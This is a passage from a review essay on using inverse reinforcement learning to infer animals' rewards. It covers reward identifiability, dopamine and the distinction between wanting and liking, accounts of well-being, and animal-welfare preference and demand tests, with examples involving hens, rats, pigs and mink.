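Changing the environment is more practical, although "sufficiently different" must be defined carefully. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of potentials. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward, that reward fits both environments and identification fails. The condition rules this out unless the potentials are trivial. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple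 experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states a similar condition for two experts who share a reward but work in different environments.

In the hen's pen, blocking the gap half the time is enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Staying put works the same way in both pens, so the two potentials must agree on each floor. The blocked crossing then means that litter and cage must have the same potential. But if the pen also has a nest box, and the way in and out of it never changes, the nest box's potential is still undetermined. A researcher could still believe either that the hen likes being in the nest box or that she only likes going in. To rule one out, the experimenter would have to interfere with that entrance too.

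The theorem needs the reward for each action to stay the same when the environment changes, which seems a serious limitation for animals. The assumption makes sense if the hen's reward is for trying to cross, but not if it is for reaching the litter, since half her attempts now fail and the average reward for an attempt falls. If the reward depends on where she ends up, shaping leaves her best policy unchanged in every environment, as Cao and colleagues note of Ng's 1999 result. No rearrangement of gaps and gates would then reveal the potential. An experimenter would need a second discount factor or a further assumption about what the reward depends on.

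Amin and Singh consider a researcher who can choose the environments. They separate representational ambiguity from *experimental* ambiguity, which a better experiment could remove. Their algorithm tracks the reward functions that are still possible and looks for the environment that will eliminate the most. For the hen, this would mean picking a pen in which the remaining reward functions predict different behaviour.

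If a researcher can choose any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. Doubling the number of places in a maze would therefore add a few environments at most. In a simple simulated maze, the method did much better than inferring the reward from one environment. But Amin and Singh describe a "very powerful learner" who can observe the agent anywhere, which an ethologist with limited space and equipment cannot do.

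Few researchers have varied the environment, even modestly. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that most earlier work had inferred rewards from a single fixed environment. All five analyses of the thirsty mice rely on one labyrinth. Yamaguchi and colleagues used three temperature gradients for their worms, but each plate covered 6 °C over the same distance, so a worm at a given temperature and rate of change had much the same possible next steps on every plate. The experiment in which monkeys steered towards virtual fireflies came closer to varying the environment, because the controls sometimes responded differently to the same movement.

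### Deciding what a reward may depend on

Researchers can also narrow the set by restricting the form of the reward, and nearly all of them do. The shaped reward in the hen's table gives −1 for a minute on litter if she was already there and 19 if she has just come from the cage. Researchers who assume that the reward depends only on the floor where she ends up can rule it out.

That restriction is too strict for the hen who crosses to litter 80% of the time and stays there 95% of the time. If only the destination mattered, she would be equally likely to end up on litter from either floor. We can instead write the reward as a fixed amount for the floor she ends up on, minus a fixed effort for crossing in either direction. With c equal to 1, her log-odds of ending up on litter are 1.39 from the cage and 2.94 from the litter. The effort of crossing lowers the first figure and raises the second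 by the same amount, so it is half the difference, 0.78. Half the sum, 2.17, is the total advantage of ending up on litter. About 0.55 of this comes from being better placed for later minutes, so the advantage of litter over cage for a single minute is 1.62.

One pen is enough to give this definite answer, but only if moving between the floors takes the same effort in both directions. If the litter is behind a raised lip, so that getting in is harder than getting out, the ambiguity returns. One reward function in Cao and colleagues' set gives the same reward for staying on either floor, adds a bonus for stepping onto the litter and subtracts a penalty for stepping off. It reproduces her 80% and 95% exactly, although it needs a bonus of about 15 and a penalty of about 17, which is hard to take seriously.

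Economists often use a different restriction. They assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state, and Rawat and Rust explain how all the other rewards follow from it. In a study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction, the anchor was giving up on the story, and the researchers set its reward at zero. That seems reasonable for readers, who can stop at any time. The hen has no equivalent option, and setting the reward of "stay in the cage" at zero would assume part of what the researcher wanted to find out. A mistaken anchor is also hard to detect, because the model still fits her behaviour perfectly even though the rewards are wrong.

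Some questions don't need a unique reward, though. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward in the set. A researcher could check whether a conclusion about the hen is one of these predictions before trying to identify the reward.

### When no animal does its best

Another approach is to keep the whole set of *compatible rewards* rather than look for a single one. The simplest version includes every reward function under which the observed animal's behaviour is optimal. Real animals seldom behave optimally, so this set may exclude the true reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, May 2026) shows how to learn from several agents when none behaves optimally.

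For each agent, the researcher sets an upper limit on how much reward it could be missing out on. The method then keeps only the reward functions under which every agent's shortfall stays within its limit. Kim and colleagues also fix the scale of the rewards, requiring them to be non-negative and add up to 1, because a shortfall of 0.1 would otherwise be meaningless.

In a simplified example, a hen's two floors share one unit of reward, x for litter and 1 − x for the cage. She spends 80% of her time on litter, and the researcher declares that her reward falls at most 0.1 short of the maximum she could get. If x were 0.9, she would get 0.74 when she could have had 0.9, a shortfall of 0.16, so x cannot be 0.9. The remaining values of x run from about 0.44 to 0.75. A second hen, who spends 95% of her time on litter and has a declared shortfall of at most 0.02, narrows the range to between about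 0.49 and 0.70.

Adding an agent can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new agent does things that no earlier agent did and its declared shortfall is small enough. They tested the method in a simulated grid with 20 shortcuts, using 20 travellers who each knew only one shortcut and so travelled badly. They measured how far the truly best route fell short under the inferred reward. This error dropped from 0.389 with one traveller to 0.043 with all 20. A version of maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it gave high rewards to whatever the travellers did often, including their mistakes.

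The method is appealing for a flock or herd, in which one sheep knows the gap in the hedge and another knows the way to the stream, but it assumes that all the animals share a reward function. Sheep may differ in what they want as well as in what they know. The method also needs the declared limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown. They suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the results hold up, but a limit that is too tight excludes the true reward from the set. For an animal, the limit is a claim about how much it loses by its mistakes, which is difficult to make without already knowing what it values.

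The problem of the constant reward also recurs here. If both floors are worth 0.5, a hen gets the same reward whichever she chooses, so no behaviour can rule out an even split. Kim and colleagues address this by picking the reward that best separates the agents from a baseline known to do much worse. If the baseline is a hen that wanders at random, this rule would pick 0.70, which is the edge of the range, and somebody set that edge by declaring a limit of 0.02.

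### Useful mistakes

A hen's mistakes can make her reward function harder to infer, but they can also help reveal it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational agent can reveal more about its reward than a rational one, provided the observer knows how it is irrational.

Suppose, to adapt one of their examples, that a hen has a handful of grain nearby and a much better pile of mealworms further off. A far-sighted hen walks to the mealworms whether she likes grain a little or not at all, so an observer can't tell from her choice whether she likes grain. A short-sighted hen doesn't plan far enough ahead to take the mealworms into account, so she stops for the grain if she likes it and ignores it if she doesn't. An observer who knows she is short-sighted can therefore learn whether she likes grain.

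Softmax choice is an example of this. If a hen picks litter 80% of the time and we already know her choice consistency, we can infer how strongly she prefers it. If she always picks litter, we can infer only that she prefers it.

Chan and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people. They altered the standard calculation of value to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. In small random environments, every kind except one based on loss aversion had some setting at which behaviour was more informative about the reward function than fully rational behaviour. They got a similar result with a simulated driver who had one of four possible reward functions and was merging into traffic. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, watching her removed less than 1% of the observer's initial uncertainty about which reward function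 she had, because she merged in the same way under all four. When she planned only three steps ahead, watching her removed about half of that uncertainty.

In the same experiments, Chan and colleagues also ran the inference with the usual softmax assumption on agents who were irrational in other ways. The results were often worse than the observer's initial guess. More data makes this sort of error worse. A softmax observer watching the short-sighted hen who stops at the grain would conclude that mealworms can't be much better than grain, and would grow more confident every time she stopped.

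The model of a hen's mistakes doesn't have to be perfect. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a model with the right type of irrationality but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed softmax choice. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. This is encouraging for work on animals, where a rough measure may be all anyone can get. But the result doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because Chan and colleagues knew which irrationalities they had put in, while someone watching a real hen has to find them out by other means.

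### What an animal study could arrange

A study could meet several of these conditions with ordinary equipment. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy exactly, which would take an endless recording, but a finite recording can give a fair estimate when there are only two floors. A hen who leaves litter in 5% of minutes, for example, will do so about 50 times in 1,000 minutes on litter. Estimating the policy of mice in the labyrinth is much harder, because they will hardly ever take some actions at some locations.

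An experimenter can also change how the pen works, by fitting a door that sometimes sticks, a one-way gate or a longer passage. Demand tests do this systematically by raising the effort needed to reach something. Keeping everything else constant is difficult, because the hen has to learn how the new pen works before her choices can be used as evidence, and in the meantime she may become hungrier or bored with the litter. If her reward changes along with the pen, the theorem no longer applies.

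A second pen would also let the researcher check the model. With one reward for each action on each floor, there are three unknowns apart from the constant, and two pens supply four log-odds. If no reward function fits all four within sampling error, something in the model is wrong, perhaps the softmax rule or the assumption that the reward stayed the same. The researcher could instead use the extra log-odds value to estimate the discount factor, but would then lose the check.

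The decision rule is the hardest part. An experimenter could measure a hen's short-sightedness separately, for example by offering her one grain now or four after a delay, and use the result to model her behaviour in the pen. Rough knowledge of this kind helped in Chan and colleagues' simulations. But the measurement only works if a hungry hen likes four grains better than one. This is reasonable to assume, but the experimenter does have to assume it in order to rule out a hen who picks what she likes least.

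## Is the inferred reward what the animal wants, what it enjoys, or what is good for it?

Suppose a researcher builds the second pen, measures the hen's short-sightedness and infers a single reward function that predicts everything she does. It gives litter a higher number than wire. The number would be the same even if the hen felt drawn to litter without enjoying it much once she was there, or enjoyed it while it made her ill. One way to find out what the number measures is to look for something inside the animal that rises and falls with it.

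### Mice in an empty arena

Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, let mice wander around a dark, empty arena with no food or task. Software divided their movements into "syllables", such as a rear, a turn or a pause, which typically lasted under half a second. A fluorescent sensor tracked dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that helps sequence movements.

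*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* used 159 sequences from this dataset, with ten syllables. The mouse's state is its current syllable, and its action is choosing the next one. The researchers inferred rewards from the syllables and compared these rewards with the dopamine recorded during the same transitions.

Ordinary IRL looks for a reward function under which the animal's real behaviour earns at least as much, on average, as the model's. But averages can't distinguish an action that always earns 1 from one that earns 0 or 2 with equal chance, although a cautious mouse would prefer the first. The new method therefore compares the full distributions of total reward. At each threshold, it penalises a reward function if the mouse's real behaviour is more likely than the model's to earn less than that threshold. The researchers tested the method on a simulated agent that chose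 a reliable goal over an erratic one on nine trips out of ten. From those ten trips, the method recovered both goals and identified the erratic one as more variable.

For the mice, the average inferred reward had a correlation of about 0.3 with the average dopamine level, so each accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. The researchers suggest that detailed features of dopamine release can be decoded from behaviour alone. That seems too strong for a correlation of 0.3, especially since earlier findings about dopamine had guided their choice of model. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they claim only to have found a compatible reward distribution, given their assumptions, and not the mouse's true reward.

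How often an animal does something could also explain part of the correlation. Markowitz and colleagues found that mice use a syllable more when it comes with more dopamine, and IRL tends to assign higher rewards to things an animal does often. Some correlation would therefore appear even if the inferred reward reflected only how often each transition occurs. The published comparison is between different reward models, and it would be useful to know how well a plain count of transitions correlates with dopamine.

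### What dopamine was doing

Dopamine affects these mice's behaviour as well as correlating with it. Markowitz and colleagues used light to trigger a burst of dopamine, similar in size to natural ones, whenever a mouse performed a chosen syllable. Some of the mice began to use that syllable more, and continued to in later sessions without the light. The researchers also trained a simulated agent to choose syllables with the recorded dopamine as its reward, and the agent's sequences came to resemble those of real mice.

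This makes it reasonable to look for dopamine in an inferred reward, but it doesn't establish that the mice enjoyed the syllables. Markowitz and colleagues offer several explanations for the dopamine. It could be an output of the motor system that helps carry out a plan. It could mark a movement as unexpected in its context, in which case an inferred reward that matched it perfectly would measure surprise. It could register a difference between what the mouse expected to sense and what it sensed. It could also be random noise that the brain mistakes for reward, although they think the orderly way behaviour changed during the sessions counts against this.

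They could not settle whether the dopamine acted as a reward or as a prediction error either. IRL does not help settle this, as the hen in the opening example shows. With a discount factor of 0.9, being on litter was worth 10 to her and being on wire was worth 9. The prediction error for a move is the reward, plus the discounted value of where she ends up, minus the value of where she was.

| What the hen does | Reward | Prediction error |
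|---|---|---|
| Stays on litter | 1 | 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 |
| Leaves litter for wire | 1 | 1 + 8.1 − 10 = −0.9 |
| Crosses from wire to litter | 0 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Stays on wire | 0 | 0 + 8.1 − 9 = −0.9 |

The prediction error is a shaped reward, with the value of each floor as its potential, so it predicts exactly the same behaviour as the original reward even though the correlation between the two columns is zero. If a recording of the hen's dopamine matched the right-hand column, a researcher who had inferred the left-hand column would find no correlation with the recording, despite having a reward that correctly predicts the hen's behaviour. Dopamine could help a researcher choose between the two only if the researcher already knew which of them dopamine carries.

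### From reward to neurons

In *NeuRL*, Kalweit, Kalweit and colleagues (2021) tried something similar with the cortex. Their rats had to hold down a lever for 1.6 seconds until they felt a vibration on the paw, then let go within 0.6 seconds to earn sugar water. The researchers divided each trial into 0.2-second steps and used IRL to assign a reward to holding on and to letting go at each step. They then trained a network to estimate those rewards from the activity of about 30 neurons in each of two rats, in an area that prepares forelimb movements.

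The resulting model was tested on trials it had not trained on. Its predictions of the exact step at which the rat let go were correct 36% of the time for one rat and 44% for the other, compared with 21% and 34% for a network that predicted actions directly from neural activity. Using the inferred reward as an intermediate step therefore helped prediction, at least in these two rats. The network also received the time since the trial began, which alone would help somewhat with a timing task.

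When Kalweit and colleagues also simulated switching off some of the neurons that connect this area to the one that carries out the movement, the simulated rats reacted more slowly. Four real rats also reacted more slowly when the researchers inhibited the same kind of neuron with light.

It's hard to read this as evidence that the cortex represents what the rat wants. The researchers inferred the rewards from the times at which each rat let go, and the neurons help prepare that movement, so the inferred rewards and the neurons' activity were almost bound to be related. They call the inferred reward the "true underlying" reward, partly because it reproduces the timing of the releases exactly. But, as in the labyrinth studies, a separate reward for every action in every state can always do that. If a rat often let go too early, the method would have to assign enough reward to letting go early,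 even though doing so never earned sugar water.

### Wanting without liking

Even a perfect match with dopamine would not show whether the animal enjoys what it pursues. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has argued since the 1990s that the brain handles wanting and enjoying separately. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence and added a study of rats with depleted dopamine. They concluded that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor learning from it. They proposed that dopamine gives rewards and their cues *incentive salience*, which draws the animal's attention to them and makes it approach.

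Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, calls this pull "wanting" and the brain's basic reaction to something pleasant "liking". He uses quotation marks because he means processes that researchers can measure, which may occur with or without a conscious feeling. Wanting in the ordinary sense can occur without this pull, as when someone wants to finish a tax return but doesn't feel drawn to it.

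To measure "liking", researchers put a drop of liquid in a rat's mouth and film its face. Sugar makes rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws, while bitter liquids make them gape and shake their heads. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food but still react to sugar in the same way. Conversely, Wyvell and Berridge reported in 2000 that injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's dopamine system, made rats press a lever more for sugar when a cue for it appeared, but did not increase their facial "liking" reactions to sugar.

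An observer using IRL would see only the pressing. If the rat went from pressing in 50% of trials to pressing in 80%, the log-odds would rise from 0 to 1.39, and the observer would mistakenly conclude that sugar had become more rewarding. Berridge and Aldridge distinguish *decision utility*, the weight a reward has in a choice, from *experienced utility*, how good the reward is when it comes. They separate both from how good the animal expects the reward to be and how good it remembers it being. IRL works from choices, so it estimates decision utility. It can account for the other three only by assuming how they affect what the animal does.

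*The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* disputes Berridge's account. It argues that dopamine acts mainly as a teaching signal, and cites the experiments on mouse syllables as support. On that view, dopamine has more to do with what the animal will repeat later than with what attracts it now. On either account, a match between the inferred reward and dopamine would not show that the animal enjoys what it is doing.

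### The lever that rats avoided

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught 12 rats that when a metal lever came through the wall and a sound played, a solution about three times as salty as seawater was about to run into their mouths through a tube. The rats found the solution disgusting. They learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A different lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing.

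After at least 50 pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they were short of sodium. Laboratory rats almost never experience this state, because their food contains plenty of salt. The next day, the salt lever appeared again, but no salt solution followed. The rats immediately approached, sniffed and nibbled the lever, although the solution had always tasted nasty to them. Their interest in the other two levers didn't change. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, again before they had retasted the solution.

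Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, the pull of a cue is

V = r + ln κ + γV′

where r is what the animal has learned about the cue, V′ is the value of what comes next, γ is the discount factor, and κ stands for the current state of the body. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value stands. Suppose that learned value is −2 and nothing of value follows. If sodium depletion raises κ to 20, the logarithm is 3 and the pull becomes +1. Since the sugar lever was no more attractive than before, κ must presumably be specific to salt.

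IRL applied to weeks of recordings from these rats would have given the salt lever a strongly negative reward, which would have been misleading on the one day when salt mattered most. A model with switching goals would have done no better, because it can only learn the goals of states in which it has data. Neither method could have inferred the new value of κ from the earlier behaviour.

The answer can also depend on which behaviour the researcher records. Robinson and Berridge note that in some earlier studies, salt-depleted rats did not perform actions that would get them salt until they had tasted it again while depleted. In other studies, depleted rats did press more on a lever associated with salt. The reward inferred for a single rat could therefore suggest that it "wants" salt if the researcher records what it approaches, but that it is indifferent to salt if the researcher records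 what it works for.

The sodium-depleted rats in this experiment showed signs of liking as well as wanting, so it isn't a clean case of wanting without liking, though it is sometimes treated as one. More than 80% of them made "liking" faces at the lever before any salt arrived, and when the salty solution came, they made about 40 times as many such faces as on any earlier day. Dopamine responses to salt seem to change too. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons in rats fell below their normal activity when the animals tasted salt before depletion, but responded more strongly to salt than to sugar after it. The lever experiment does show that an animal can suddenly want something it has only ever disliked. The amphetamine and dopamine-depletion studies are better evidence that wanting and liking can diverge at the same moment.

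### Can a rat's face show pleasure?

All of this relies on facial reactions as a measure of "liking", but they may be unreliable. Rats still stick out their tongues at sugar and gape at bitter liquids after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain from the brainstem. If the reactions can happen without most of the brain, they may happen without any pleasure. Licking also takes liquid in and gaping gets rid of it, so the reactions might show only whether the rat is about to swallow.

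In the salt experiment, the rats' facial reactions depended on their needs and on what they had learned, as one would expect of pleasure. The same solution produced disgust on one day and "liking" on another, whereas a reflex tied to the taste would not have changed. The lever produced "liking" faces even when the rat had nothing in its mouth to swallow. The reactions could still be the outward part of an unconscious evaluation, a possibility that Berridge's quotation marks around "liking" allow for.

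A more practical difficulty is that the method relies on reactions to taste. A rat's tongue movements can indicate that it likes sugar, but hens have no known expression that indicates they like litter. Even for rats, nobody has a comparable measure for company, shelter or exploring a maze. Those are most of the things the animal studies have inferred rewards for.

### Three accounts of a good life

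Even if a researcher could measure both how much the hen wants litter and how much she enjoys it, whether litter is good for her would still depend on what makes her life go well. Philosophers usually divide theories of well-being into three kinds.

On a preference account, a hen's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. The inferred reward looks most useful here, since researchers infer it from her choices. But many defenders of preference accounts think that choosing something is not enough for it to benefit her. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes a behavioural desire, a disposition to bring something about, from genuine attraction to it, and argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being. On his view, a hen who crosses to the litter out of habit would satisfy a behavioural desire but gain nothing. IRL would assign the same reward whether she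 crossed out of habit or because she was genuinely attracted to the litter.

On a hedonic account, a hen's welfare depends on how good or bad her experiences feel. Her choices are only evidence of those feelings, and the amphetamine study shows how they can mislead. They can still be fairly good evidence, because animals that enjoyed what harmed them would tend to leave fewer descendants. Pleasure, pursuit and benefit should therefore often go together in the environment where a species evolved. A hen's taste for litter is a plausible example, since scratching finds food and dust bathing keeps her feathers in good condition.

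On an objective account of welfare, some things are good for a hen whether or not she seeks or enjoys them. A typical list might include health, company, and the chance to scratch and dust-bathe. An inferred reward is only indirectly relevant here, for example if the list includes being able to act on her own preferences.

Marian Stamp Dawkins, a biologist who has spent much of her career studying chickens, asks whether animals in someone's care are healthy and whether they have what they want. Vets can examine the first question and behavioural scientists the second, without first solving the problem of consciousness. An inferred reward could help answer the second question. It can't replace an answer to the first, because the calculation reflects an animal's health only if it changes what the animal does.

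If a hen chooses litter and is healthy on it, the answers to the two questions agree, and her keeper has a strong case for providing it on any of the three accounts. If the litter is damp and full of parasites and she still chooses it, the answers conflict, which shows that something is wrong. The obvious fix is to give her clean litter, but some conflicts have no such fix.

### When animals choose what harms them

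Chickens bred for meat grow extremely fast and have large appetites. The breeding hens, which have to live much longer than the birds that people eat, become obese if they can eat as much as they like, and more of them go lame or die early. Farmers therefore feed them far less than they would choose, and the hens spend much of their lives hungry. Neither way of feeding them satisfies both of Dawkins's questions, which are whether animals are healthy and whether they have what they want. A reward function inferred from the hens' behaviour would strongly favour more food.

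A hen's choice to eat is good evidence that she wants the food, but hardly any evidence about how much she minds being lame. Suppose that an extra meal is worth 1 to her today and contributes to lameness 100 days from now. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the lameness counts for 0.37 of its full size, so the observer will infer from her eating that she thinks the added lameness is less than 2.7 times as bad as the meal is good. But if her real discount factor is 0.9, she would eat the meal even if the lameness were more than 30,000 times as bad. She also almost certainly doesn't know that the meal affects her legs.

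In a study published in 1985, Bozarth and Wise gave rats unlimited access to intravenous cocaine, and 90% of them died within 30 days. A reward function fitted to the rats' lever-pressing would rate cocaine very highly.

*Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* summarises an explanation for this kind of behaviour from Berridge and Terry Robinson, his co-author on the 1998 review. They propose that repeated exposure to a drug makes the dopamine system more sensitive to the drug and its cues, so "wanting" grows whether or not the drug gives any more pleasure. In the paper on salt, Berridge and a different Robinson, Mike, add that addicts might even come to "want" a drug that they know will be unpleasant, as the rats wanted the lever. That is an extrapolation, because no rat in the experiment took a drug. The depleted rats needed salt,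 so their attraction to the lever served them well and a keeper who ignored it would have harmed them, whereas the rats on cocaine needed protection from what attracted them. In both cases an observer would record an animal heading straight for a lever, and the inferred rewards could be identical.

The three accounts give different explanations of what went wrong for the cocaine rats. On an objective account, their deaths were bad for them. On a hedonic account, the answer depends on how the drug felt, how its absence felt, and the pleasures of the life they lost, none of which anyone measured. The harm is hardest to explain on a preference account, because the rats got what they chose. Defenders of this account often reply that only informed preferences count, meaning what the individual would choose if it understood the consequences. This standard is sensible for a person deciding whether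 to smoke, but it is harder to apply to a rat, because we have no behaviour from a rat that understands addiction from which to infer its reward function.

Fitting a reward function more closely to an animal's behaviour won't show how much the animal's health should count against its choices. Someone has to decide that, and a person or an AI system that overrode those choices would be relying on that decision.

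### The thermostat's reward function

The discussion so far has assumed that the hen has interests and asked which of them the reward represents, but IRL works without that assumption. For example, suppose a thermostat set to 20 °C has a slightly faulty switch, so it turns the heating on 98% of the time when the room is colder than that. Its state is the temperature, and its actions are on and off. An observer who knows how rooms warm up can infer a reward function that peaks at 20 °C, the same temperature as the peak for the well-fed worms.

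The thermostat's log-odds of turning on the heating in a cold room are ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.89, nearly three times the hen's 1.39 for litter. The size of the fitted number therefore doesn't show how much a subject cares, since the thermostat doesn't care about warmth.

Some reward function fits any set of choice probabilities, so a successful fit is equally likely whether the system feels nothing or a great deal, and it isn't evidence for or against sentience. The case for sentience in worms or hens has to rest on other evidence, such as their nervous systems or their responses to injury and painkillers.

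A defender of the method could reply that the comparison is unfair, because some animals evaluate their options, while a thermostat only responds. The salt-depleted rats, for example, could not have been repeating something that had worked before, because the lever had never led to anything pleasant. They must have combined a memory of what the lever predicted with their bodies' present needs to form a new assessment. On some philosophical views, pleasure and displeasure simply are assessments of this kind, ways in which things seem good or bad to the animal. If so, an animal that evaluates its options has much of what it takes to have interests.

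I think this reply is right about the difference but overstates what it shows. The formula for the salt lever performs the same reassessment by adding two numbers. Markowitz and colleagues' simulated agent also chose between syllables by assigning each a value, and nobody supposes that it enjoyed them. Evaluation may well be necessary for having preferences that matter morally, but it evidently also occurs in things that have no such preferences. And the evidence that rats evaluate options this way came from an experiment that changed their bodies and tested them before they could learn, which is very different from fitting a reward to a recording.

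Other experiments get closer to what the animal experiences. Carey and Fry (1995) gave pigs a drug that causes anxiety and trained them to press one lever repeatedly when drugged and to alternate between two levers when not. The pigs then used the "anxious" pattern when something other than the drug had made them anxious. They seem to have recognised something common to these states, and the feeling of anxiety is an obvious candidate. But they may have responded to a signal in their bodies without being aware of it, much as some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they say they cannot see.

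## What do controlled preference tests add to recorded behaviour?

In most IRL studies of animals, researchers start with a recording and then infer what the animal might have wanted. Since the early 1970s, animal welfare scientists have mostly started with a question, such as whether hens mind standing on wire, and then built a choice that should answer it. This is called a preference test.

The idea goes back to the *Report of the Technical Committee to Enquire into the Welfare of Animals* (1965), produced by a British government committee on intensive farming chaired by F. W. Rogers Brambell. In an appendix, the ethologist W. H. Thorpe raised the possibility of "asking" animals where they would rather live. His example was a group of African buffalo that had been kept in pens before their release into Nairobi National Park. At nightfall they went back towards the buildings and tried to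 get into the paddocks. Thorpe thought their choice was useful evidence because they had experienced both kinds of place.

### The hens and the committee

The committee had criticised "chicken wire", a fine hexagonal netting, as a floor for caged hens because it thought their feet were badly suited to gripping the wire. It recommended a heavier rectangular mesh. Hughes and Black tested this advice in 1973. *Preference and Motivation Testing* (Fraser and Matthews, 1997) describes their study as the first experiment to use a preference test on a question about farm animals' welfare. They compared the materials in pairs by dividing each cage into two sections with different floors, and recorded how much time the hens spent on each. The hens had no strong preferences, but overall they slightly favoured the chicken wire.

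The experts' advice did not match what the hens chose, but it may still have been right about their feet. A floor can be comfortable to stand on today and cause sores over a year, and Hughes and Black measured only the time hens spent on each floor. Time is also a crude measure of choice, because a hen who sleeps on one floor for eight hours may have chosen it only once, and the softmax formula requires a count of separate choices.

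The test also couldn't explain why the hens preferred one floor to another, because the materials differed in several ways at once. Later researchers therefore measured the floors too. Fraser and Matthews describe a study of young pigs in which Farmer and Christison measured each floor's grip, roughness and how much heat it drew from the body. Weaned pigs tended to choose floors with good grip, while very young piglets chose floors that kept them warm. This is close to fitting feature weights in IRL, with the advantage that the researchers could choose the floors, whereas Takemura and colleagues had to use an existing land-use map for their gulls.

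The design of a test can also affect which option an animal appears to prefer. In 1977, Marian Dawkins let hens move freely between battery cages and larger pens for 12 hours, and they spent a good deal of time in the cages. She then used a T-shaped maze in which hens chose between five minutes in a cage and five minutes in an outdoor run, and they tended to choose the run. One possible reason for the difference is that a hen loses little by entering a cage she can leave at any time. Another is that the alternative to the cage was a pen in the first test and an outdoor run in the second.

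Two studies of how much room sows want when they are about to give birth reached opposite conclusions. In the first, sows used the narrowest of three stalls more often than the wider two, and in the second they strongly preferred the widest. Fraser and Matthews point out that the stalls in the first study had solid sides and open ends, so the narrow stall gave the most cover and the sow could walk straight through, whereas in the second study she had to back out. A model with stall width as its only feature would have had a negative weight on width in the first study and a positive weight in the second.

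### Making animals pay

A simple choice is also weak evidence of how much an animal minds going without its favourite. Fraser and Matthews contrast a trivial preference, for grapes over cherries, with a serious one, for a house over a dungeon. A preference test can detect even a trivial preference because each animal tries all the options in nearly the same place and time, which keeps background variation low.

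Dawkins's first solution was to compare one desire with another that people understand better. She trained hens to choose between a cage with litter and a cage with food, then tested them after zero, three or twelve hours without food. Their desire to dust-bathe was about as strong as their desire to eat after three hours without food.

*Demand tests* use effort instead. The experimenter puts a weight on a door, or requires more presses of a lever, and records how often the animal still pays. The usual measure is the *elasticity of demand*, which is the percentage change in use for a 1% rise in price. With two prices, researchers can estimate it as

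elasticity = ln(visits at new price / visits at old price) / ln(new price / old price)

Suppose an experimenter doubles the weight on the doors to a pool and a box of toys:

| Door weight | Visits to pool | Total pushed for pool | Visits to toys | Total pushed for toys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 20 | 10 kg | 20 | 10 kg |
| 1 kg | 16 | 16 kg | 5 | 5 kg |

The elasticity is ln(16/20) / ln 2, or −0.32, for the pool and ln(5/20) / ln 2, or −2, for the toys. Demand for the pool is *inelastic* (its elasticity is between 0 and −1), so the animal does more total work when the weight increases. Demand for the toys is elastic. The animal visits both equally often at 0.5 kg, so an observer who recorded only that week would have missed the difference.

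Matthews and Ladewig found a similar contrast in pigs that pressed a plate with their noses. As the number of presses required for each reward rose from 1 to 30, the pigs pressed more for food and so kept the amount they got fairly constant. They did not keep up their contact with another pig in the same way.

An elasticity depends on which effort the experimenter counts. Suppose an animal has to climb a tall tunnel to reach a platform, and the climb takes as much effort as pushing a 1 kg door. Doubling the door's weight from 0.5 to 1 kg then raises the total effort only from the equivalent of 1.5 kg to 2 kg. If visits fall from 20 to 16, the elasticity is −0.32 when the experimenter leaves the climb out of the calculation and −0.78 when they include it.

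The kind of effort a test requires can also affect its result. Dawkins (1981), in *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens*, found that hens would walk into cages so small that they could hardly turn round if that was the only way to get litter. Lagadic and Faure (1987), in *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types*, found instead that litter was a low priority compared with more space. Their hens had to peck a key to move a motorised barrier that enlarged the cage. Hens naturally peck for food and walk to new places, so Fraser and Matthews question whether pecking can properly measure a hen's desire for space.

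Researchers using a demand test also can't assume that the animal anticipates the consequences of its choice. Hens keep using trap-nests, which shut behind them and hold them for hours without food, water or company. As the welfare scientist Ian Duncan argued, this doesn't show that they want the nest more than they dislike confinement. They may not take the confinement into account when they go in.

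### What mink paid for a pool

The best-known demand test concerns American mink, which hunt in and around water in the wild but live in small wire cages on fur farms. Farmers could reasonably argue that the animals had adapted, since they were healthy and bred well. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, tested whether the mink still wanted things their cages lacked.

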